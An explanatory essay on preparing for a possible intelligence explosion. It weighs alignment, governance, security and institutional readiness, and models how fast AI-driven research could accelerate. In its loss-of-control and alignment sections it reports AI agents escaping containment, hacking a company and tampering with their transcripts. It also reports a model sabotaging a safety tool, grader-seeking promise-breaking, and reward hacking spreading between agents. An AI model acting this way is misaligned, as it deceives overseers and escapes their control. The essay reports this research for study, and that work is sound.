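# Preparing for a rapid transition to advanced AI: how alignment, governance, security and institutions compare in importance

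## The four kinds of preparation and what they are meant to prevent

In a rapid transition to advanced AI, AI systems go from roughly matching human researchers to far surpassing people in most fields within months or a few years. The main reason to expect this is that AI systems have begun to do the work of building AI. At Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, the share of research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These figures come from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Better systems take over more of this work and do it faster, which produces still better systems. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.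 If the loop is strong enough, it could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. Nobody yet knows whether one will happen.

The speed of change would be a problem even if every new technology were welcome. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a thought experiment in which the technological and political history of 1925 to 2025 is compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. In a second version, the century runs at its ordinary pace, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This version is closer to the real worry, because elections, court calendars and human brains would not speed up along with the technology.

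### The four kinds of work

There is no agreed list of what to prepare. Chan and colleagues give policymakers three priorities, while the writer Benjamin Todd lists eleven in *What would actually reduce AI risk*. Most of what they and others propose falls under alignment, governance, security or institutional readiness, though these categories overlap.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody can check. Developers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot look up what a system will do in a new situation. One project on Todd's list is to study the inner workings of models well enough to predict when they are honest. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* sets a demanding standard for success: people must build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than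 any human), get its main benefits and still keep control. By this standard, never building superintelligent AI avoids the problem but does not solve it. "AI control" is a related set of methods for noticing and stopping bad behaviour by a system whose alignment has failed.

Governance means rules, standards and agreements that bind AI developers. For example, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to publish their policies for handling catastrophic risks (Winter and Bullock, *Radical Optionality*, 2026). Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider a much stronger measure, a limit on how far capabilities may rise within a given period.

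Security protects models, research secrets and computing systems from theft, sabotage and misuse. The most valuable things to protect are the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Security work includes running risky tests on an air-gapped network, one with no outside connection, so that thieves cannot take the weights and the AI system cannot escape. Todd doubts that the companies can currently keep out a determined national adversary, but better security would still reduce the number of groups able to steal a model and lengthen the time they need.

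Institutional readiness is the ability of governments, courts, companies and civil society to notice what is happening, decide and act in time, and keep power in check. An example is an emergency plan, rehearsed in advance, for a sudden loss of control over AI or a wave of job losses. Readiness differs from governance roughly as a fire brigade differs from a building code. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should hold off on heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the capacity to regulate well later. They want that spending to start immediately because it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible legal powers.

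### The three dangers

Chan and colleagues sort the added risks of an intelligence explosion into three groups, which is useful because the risks need different remedies.

Change could happen faster than society can steer it or adapt to it. Biological attacks, cyberattacks and labour market upheaval are risks of advanced AI at any speed, but a rapid transition would bring them sooner and leave less time to respond. The problem is worst where a threat speeds up and its remedy does not. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject every dose of vaccine. In computer security, both attack and repair are largely digital, so defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

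Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop or correct them. As people withdraw from AI research, they lose chances to catch faults and eventually the expertise to recognise them. A misaligned system that helps to train its successor could pass on its misalignment. Chan and colleagues point to an incident, disclosed in July 2026, in which OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without authorisation, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Chan and colleagues fear a much worse outcome than this containment failure, in which systems keep running outside their operators' infrastructure and nobody can shut them down.

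The remaining danger is that checks on power will erode. States, companies and branches of government restrain one another only while none of them can plan and act far more effectively than the others. A state might use AI to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who expect this have a reason to strike first. Within a country, anyone who seizes power has so far needed many people to go along with it, and automating the work of the state reduces that number. Todd also warns of round-the-clock surveillance of every citizen and a robotic army loyal to one person.

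This last danger does not require a misaligned AI. The essay *Alignment Is Not All You Need* assumes that people have already solved malfunction, misuse, alignment and global coordination, and concludes that whoever controls the AI systems would still control the world's productive capacity. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a human power grab would probably become possible before an AI takeover, because AI systems can seize power more easily with help from willing people who already have some.

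All three dangers are uncertain. AI systems may surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before they do so in general, and slow experiments and supply chains may hold back progress in the physical world. Chan and colleagues accept both points but think the stakes justify preparing anyway.

Most preparations act on more than one danger:

| | Change outruns society | Loss of control | Erosion of checks on power |
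|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Supplies AI help that defenders can trust | Its main target | Helps only if systems also refuse illegitimate orders |
| Governance | Pacing buys time | Safety conditions before a company scales up automated research | Disclosure of what companies can do; treaties between states |
| Security | Slows the spread of dangerous capabilities | Contains a system that tries to escape | Denies stolen models to rivals and autocrats |
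| Institutional readiness | Its main target | Emergency plans and means of shutting systems down | AI tools for citizens and for oversight between branches of government |

Some of these effects can be harmful. *How to Make the Future Better*, from the research group Forethought, recommends strong protection against model theft to keep autocracies from dominating. But Chan and colleagues list the spread of capabilities as one thing that could preserve checks on power, and perfect protection would leave a model with the few who already have it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a similar example from governance, where merging all advanced AI development into a single project would ease the competitive pressure to cut corners on safety but also concentrate a great deal of power.

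### Largest, most useful, most urgent

"What matters most?" can mean at least three things here: which problem is largest, where one more person or dollar would help most, or which work has to come first. People who agree on one of these can disagree on another without noticing that they have switched questions.

How much good extra work on a problem does depends on more than the problem's size. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, splits the good done by an extra unit of effort into scale (how much better the world would be with the problem solved), solvability (what fraction of the problem a doubling of effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little effort the problem gets already). If *S* is the value of solving the whole problem, *f* the fraction that a doubling would solve and *R* the resources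 now going in, an extra unit does roughly *S* × *f* / *R* of good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misalignment is three times as large a problem as power concentration and equally solvable, but has ten times as many people working on it. One more person would then do about three times as much good working on power concentration as on misalignment.

Dickens reasons this way in *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap*, a review commissioned by the think tank Rethink Priorities. Dickens considers misalignment the gravest risk from AI but recommends policy advocacy over technical research, mainly because advocacy receives far less money. Headcounts are less clear evidence of neglect. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022, so the two fields were nearly equal in size.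 Dickens's case therefore relies on funding and on a finer division between people who research policies and people who try to get them adopted. Finer divisions can mislead. 80,000 Hours warns that a well-chosen narrow problem will tend to rank above a broad one, and that neglect is a good sign only when others have stayed away for bad reasons.

Urgency is a separate consideration. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argues that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to understand, so specific research done decades ahead could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Ord's examples of work that loses value when delayed are correcting a wrong course, building skills and influence, recruiting people who will recruit others, and research with many stages that must be done in sequence.

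Some opportunities also have their own deadlines. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree now that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains. Each country might well prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one side has won, it has no reason to sign. Such a treaty could matter less than alignment and still need to come before most alignment research. Preparing for nanotechnology, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect late in the process, can mostly wait.

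Uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive further complicates the choice. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) calculates the value of extra work on a problem by multiplying the chance of facing the problem by the chance that the extra work solves it. If advanced AI comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on its safety, so each bit of work counts for more. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median guesses that AI within 20 years was 0.22 times as likely as AI in the following 50, that present work on the early case was 1.5 times as well targeted as work on the late case, and that the late case would eventually get ten times as much work. Multiplying these numbers makes extra work on the early case about three times as valuable. In a second model, where work today attracts more work later, work on the late case was 50% more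 valuable. At most eight people guessed each number, so the ratios deserve little weight, but the reasoning explains how an early scenario can deserve more effort than a late one even if it is much less likely.

### Substitutes and complements

So far each preparation has stood alone. In practice the value of one depends on how much of the others the world has.

Preparations are substitutes when one can make up for a lack of another. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes prevention, response and resilience as successive layers of defence, each of which blocks most risks. If each of three independent layers lets through half of what reaches it, one eighth gets past them all, and halving the share that any one layer lets through halves the total. A planner can then work on whichever layer is cheapest to improve. Alignment and containment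 are roughly substitutes in this sense, because an isolated network can limit the damage if alignment fails.

Complements are preparations that each lose most of their value without the other. If a good outcome needs both aligned AI and working checks on power, and the chances of getting them are independent, at 90% and 50%, the overall chance is 45%. Perfect alignment would raise it only to 50%, while increasing the chance of working checks to 90% would raise it to 81%. If the chance of alignment is instead 10%, the same improvement in checks raises the total from 5% to 9%, whereas increasing the chance of alignment to 50% raises it to 25%. Effort is therefore best spent on whichever condition is less likely to be met, and people who disagree about priorities often disagree about which one that is. The 80,000 Hours formula also needs care here, because progress on one part may achieve almost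 nothing until the other parts are in place.

Several of the most important pairings look complementary. A slowdown achieves little unless somebody uses the time, whether for alignment research or something else. It also fails if a less cautious group can steal the leading model and carry on, which is why Todd treats security as a condition for gaining any extra time at all. In contrast, a sufficiently capable and trustworthy AI might substitute for much human preparation by designing vaccines, drafting treaties and advising officials. Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024) collects work that is not primarily about alignment, most of which would be valuable even if aligned AI were certain.

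Some people think alignment determines how everything else turns out, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and an aligned one could solve the remaining problems. Others, including MacAskill and Moorhouse, argue that even aligned AI could lead to a bad outcome if the world is unprepared, because some dangers arrive before it can help and some remedies are available only beforehand.

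## How fast the transition could be and what speed does to the time available

How much people can prepare beforehand depends on how strongly progress in AI speeds up further progress. AI tools already speed up AI development, but a one-off boost would only make future systems arrive earlier. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner.

### The feedback loop

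In this loop, better AI systems add to the research workforce, which then builds better systems. Software improvements feed back quickly because a company can put a better model to work on research almost as soon as it exists. Hardware improvements take years because someone has to build the factories. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on an explosion driven by software alone, with a roughly constant stock of chips.

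AI systems could do the work of millions of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If a researcher's day of work takes that many tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and it assumes that expert-level systems would need about as much computing power as today's. Even the low end, 2 million, is far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

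More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, though. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, the same rate of progress has required more and more research labour, because people find the easy ideas first. Progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the remaining problems get harder.

### How long a tenfold speed-up would take

Suppose AI systems do all of the research. Call the quality of their software *A*, the amount of research labour *E*, and the proportional rate at which *A* grows *g*. Economists often describe innovation with a formula of this kind:

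*g* ∝ *E*ᵖ / *A*ᵇ

Here *p* measures how much extra labour helps, and *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves. The returns to research effort, *r*, equal *p* / *b*.

Under full automation, the labour comes from the software. A company that makes its models twice as efficient can run twice as many of them on the same chips, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The formula becomes *g* ∝ *A*ᵖ⁻ᵇ, and since *A* itself grows at the rate *g*,

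d*g*/d*t* = (*p* − *b*)*g*² = *b*(*r* − 1)*g*²

If *r* is below 1, the right-hand side is negative and progress slows down. If *r* is exactly 1, the pace never changes. If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up, and more and more sharply, because *g* enters as a square. Solving for the moment when the pace reaches ten times its starting value *g*₀ gives

*t* = 0.9 / (*b*(*r* − 1)*g*₀)

Chan and colleagues take their numbers from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The averages are 1.40 for *p* and 1.01 for *b*. Software improvements now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months, which makes *g*₀ about 0.154 a month. With these values the formula gives 15 months. Chan and colleagues get about 17, mainly because they add up the doublings one by one and treat the pace as fixed during each. They round this to a year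 and a half. By then, about five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does today.

The time a tenfold speed-up takes depends heavily on *r*. With *b* at 1 and the same starting pace, it takes six and a half months if *r* is 1.9, almost two and a half years if *r* is 1.2, and nearly ten years if *r* is 1.05. In the last case, the takeoff is slow even though the loop is accelerating.

The existing data are not enough to tell which of these is right. The 90% intervals for the three areas run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three *r* could easily be below 1. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labour by counting authors on published papers, over years in which computing power was growing fast. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra computing power, which would make the estimates of *r* too high. The average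 *p* of 1.4 is a reason to suspect this, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. One would expect the speed to less than double, since people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

Other errors bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made to models after their main training. They also treat researchers as interchangeable, though many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one. An *r* somewhat above 1 is a reasonable central guess, but the model's date for a tenfold speed-up deserves little confidence.

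### What could hold the loop back

*r* already includes diminishing returns, but the simple model leaves out computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time however clever the researcher is.

Researchers test ideas by training models, which uses chips. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and large runs by the same factor. If small experiments are informative enough, the limit is much weaker. Developers already extrapolate from very small models to larger ones, but Chan and colleagues think nobody has the data to say how far this can go. A survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation is weak evidence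 that chips are scarcer than staff. To keep their coding agents for three months, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

Data could also run short. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models overcome this shortage by generating their own attempts and learning from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research, because a model can make a change and soon measure the result. Biology often requires slow physical experiments. An explosion could therefore be very uneven, with superhuman programmers arriving long before superhuman biologists.

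Tasks that AI cannot do become more important as it takes over everything else. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, considers a case where only coding gets faster. If the other work took half of everyone's time and nothing can replace it, even instant coding could at most double output. Real work usually allows some substitution between tasks, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his analysis. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

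In the model above, the same numbers make the rate of progress infinite less than two months after it reaches ten times today's rate. Nobody expects that to happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the problem to an assumption that improvements feed back instantly. In reality, each round of improvement takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. The slowest single step in a round appears to be the training run, which can last three months or more.

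In a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they take one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after that, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if every doubling takes at least, say, a month, only a finite number fit into any finite period, and the speed stays finite. Ord proves more generally that, however large the gain from each round of improvement, progress can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time per round shrinks towards zero fast enough.

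Ord thinks a lower limit on generation time is very likely. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but if the underlying model stays the same, those gains soon run out. Better training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. On this view, growth would speed up as machines replaced people in the development process, settle at a much higher steady rate, and then level off as it approached some limit.

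Such a limit rules out infinite improvement but not an intelligence explosion. If each round took a month and improved the software by half, its quality would rise about 130-fold in a year, compared with about sixfold at today's pace. Still, in a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said he thought recursive self-improvement probably would not set off an intelligence explosion, though he found one credible.

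*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) makes the stronger claim that experiments cause delays that no amount of intelligence can remove. Luuk simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent chooses better tests, but each test takes just as long. An agent that picks a good test by insight 90% of the time can therefore advance at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time. In the simulations, it advanced 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast. Even an agent with perfect judgement, which otherwise finished in 9.4 units of time, needed 902 when each test took 100 times as long, as it might in a laboratory instead of on a computer.

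The nine-fold cap follows almost directly from the set-up. Luuk's agents cannot invent a quicker test, whereas real scientists sometimes do. Luuk is also arguing against takeoffs lasting from minutes to a couple of weeks, and delays that rule those out could still allow one that lasts a year. AI research is also mostly digital, and Luuk accepts that the delays constrain digital work least. The argument is more convincing about what an advanced AI could do afterwards in medicine, manufacturing or weapons than about how quickly such an AI could arrive.

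### What the companies' figures show

The most detailed outside look at a company comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks at about twice what it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

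Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analysis choices, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

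The pace of AI progress can also nearly double without much help from AI-driven research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on a broad index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, and it came well before AI systems did much research.

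The Anthropic figures also show that progress speeds up by much less than employees' productivity. Employees using the best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive, though METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because they were given with little thought in informal polls. In April 2026, Anthropic had estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it was then seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean a gain of about 40 times, but guessed that 5 times would be enough. If METR is right that the rate of progress has since doubled, mostly because of AI, Redwood's guess looks closer than Anthropic's estimate.

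In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

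In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported success rates for agents working unaided. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so these figures do not measure the models alone.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI's staff credit people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models, though one researcher who works on the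 first stage of training credited an agent with important ideas. Tasks where agents still lag, such as writing serving software and coming up with key ideas, could slow the whole process.

OpenAI's overall progress seems to have sped up less than Anthropic's. Its internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about a sixth faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI has also published a measure of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this measure changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and then made a huge leap with GPT-6.2. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

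Chan and colleagues note that Google has reported using AI in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or generating research ideas, though how much varies by task. Wide use of AI is not by itself evidence of faster progress, because the work that people still do may limit its speed.

Forecasts that extrapolate benchmark results are more aggressive than any of this. METR tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Chan and colleagues note that this length has doubled about every three months since 2024, and that if the trend continues, models could complete projects of several months by mid-2028. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real research is messier than benchmark tasks. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time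 grew much more slowly than such forecasts predict. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a similar gap. In November 2026, Epoch tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for an employee.

Naam's objection is a good argument against precise dates but a less convincing one that the loop is weak, since Anthropic's progress may have doubled while its researchers still used AI mostly as an assistant. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion but are probably getting close. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that finding. Nobody has measured *r* under full automation, which has not happened yet.

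### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is an interview study of researchers' expectations. The interviewers invited 182 researchers and spoke to the 25 who accepted, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The interviewers found 7 of the 25 through published papers, 8 through conference workshops and the other 10 through personal contacts and recommendations.

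Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with coding, then takes over parts of a research project, and finally runs whole projects. They disagreed about what would happen after that, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at AI companies.

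The sample is small and probably tilted towards people who already cared about the question, so 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The interviews also took place a year before most of the company figures above. They are more useful for the reasons people gave, especially about secrecy. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release their best AI research models, half expected companies to keep them to themselves and a fifth expected a public release. As reasons to keep the models private, twelve of the 25 mentioned the wish to stay ahead of competitors, and ten mentioned that chips serving customers cannot do research at the same time. As a reason to release them, ten mentioned the companies' need for revenue.

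Secrecy would shorten the warning that everyone else gets, and to some extent it already has. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its pace had not changed apart from a single jump. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

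### What speed does to preparation

A faster pace does not shorten the calendar, but it puts more AI progress into each month. The table converts some fixed periods into progress at today's rate:

| Pace of AI progress | Progress during a nine-month legislative process | Progress that separates a leader from a rival three months behind | Time for a year of today's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 9 months | 3 months | 12 months |
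| Twice today's | 18 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Ten times today's | 7.5 years | 2.5 years | About 5 weeks |

If progress were ten times faster, nine months would bring as much change as 7.5 years do at the normal pace, so a legislature that took nine months over a bill would be writing rules for long-outdated systems. A rival only a few months behind could face a far more capable opponent. Ord adds that bigger jumps between models would leave society less chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems cause.

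The table assumes a steady pace, but in an explosion the pace would keep rising, so the starting date matters a great deal. In the simple model with Chan and colleagues' numbers, a nine-month process that began on the first day of full automation would span only about 13 months of progress at today's rate. The next six months would bring more than two years' worth. Anyone who waited for an unmistakable speed-up before starting would do the work when progress was fastest.

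Some defences would speed up too. The main example is software repair, because it is digital, though defenders lose some of the advantage if a person has to approve and install every patch. Alignment research is also largely digital, and AI might accelerate it too.

Vaccines would gain much less. As an invented example, suppose it takes a year to protect a population against a new virus: three months to design the vaccine and analyse data, and nine months to test it on people, manufacture it and give the injections. AI that did the first part ten times as fast would cut the total only to about nine months and one week. If AI progress were also ten times as fast, those nine months would again bring 7.5 years' worth of advances, some of which might help people design more viruses.

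Slow steps can also help defenders. An attacker who needs a new machine or material has to wait for it. In Luuk's simulations, mandatory approvals cut a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times in a digital setting. The faster an agent can do everything else, the larger the share of its time it spends waiting for permission. But somebody has to build those approvals into the system before the agent arrives.

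Chan and colleagues make the same point about legal, institutional and physical safeguards, which can take years to establish. A software company could set up automated patching in the middle of an explosion, with help from the new AI systems, but a government that ordered a vaccine factory only then would still have to wait for it to be built.

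## The case for putting technical alignment first, and the replies

Many people who expect superhuman AI think that alignment settles everything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this the "all or nothing" view and rejects it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A serious alignment failure in a very capable system may be irreversible.
2. A fast transition leaves no room for trial and error.
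3. Each generation of AI systems helps to build the next, so one generation can pass its flaws on to another.
4. An aligned superhuman system could help solve the other problems.

The argument also needs an unstated premise, that serious misalignment is reasonably likely. Much of the disagreement turns out to be about that.

### Where speed matters

Whether a failure is irreversible depends mainly on how capable the system is. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) who co-founded the research nonprofit Resolution, points out that in ordinary AI development, developers notice when an experiment produces a weak model and try again, whereas a sufficiently capable misaligned system might stop them from doing so. He adds that gathering resources and keeping options open are normal parts of good planning, so training a model to plan better also strengthens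 the behaviour that would make a misaligned one dangerous. Both points would hold even if the transition took twenty years.

The lack of room for trial and error, in contrast, comes almost entirely from the speed of the transition. Suppose developers need three months to discover a flaw in a model, find the cause and train a corrected version. A ten-year transition would give them about 40 chances to do this, and a one-year transition only four. If progress were faster, a correction might also no longer apply to the newest systems by the time it was ready.

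Once models write training code or grade other models, they can pass flaws on to their successors at any pace of development. A faster transition makes those flaws harder to catch because people have less time to inspect each generation. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on those tasks. The model learned to cheat, and when researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Standard corrective training made it behave well in chat but not in programming. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced its misbehaviour beyond the cheating. So a flawed model can damage the checks on its successors, but developers have at least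 one remedy that helps.

In a fast transition, an aligned system could help sooner, when more of the other problems still lay ahead. But legislators and voters would have less time to understand its advice and act on it.

A slow transition removes most of the urgency from the case for putting alignment first, but its most serious claim, that some failures cannot be undone, still applies.

### How far alignment is from solved

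Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores each attempt and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. A model could learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell which it has learned by watching its behavior.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what models believed. The researchers generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The grader's and leadership's preferences had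 to conflict because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that everyone else wants the same thing.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

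| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken its promise at roughly the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the 9% figure is more informative. The model became honest when it thought honesty would score well, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

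Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, to check whether the model sided with the grader in general. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, it increasingly did so as training went on, while its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. To test the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method correctly identified whom the model was trained to please in most cases, but it had trouble with the model trained to please users.

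This is one training run of an older model, so it does not show how often models on sale today behave this way. It is still worrying, because ordinary training produced the tendency and the usual remedy may not remove it. Developers normally fix bad behaviour by adding training examples where that behaviour scores badly, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well on those too.

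Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) examines reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The agents received programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

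Catching cheats did not reliably deter other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem (70%, compared with 32% of those who had not). In networks of 256 agents, where Vaid had planted a single cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

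Other results from the same experiments are more encouraging. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test all 84 times. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but with two warnings only 2 did. But once the record included an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

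Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments, used only programming tasks, and ran about four fifths of the 20,111 agents on a single OpenAI model. The 94% measures how readily cheating can spread under conditions that favour it, and real teams of agents may cheat much less. Still, a developer that tests its models one at a time would miss cheating that spreads between agents.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of models from different developers. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least over 25 scenarios, at a rate of 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated at a rate of 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Opus 5.5 had a perfect record in Vaid's test of accepted cheats but not in this comparison, so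 a clean result on one kind of task is weak evidence about others.

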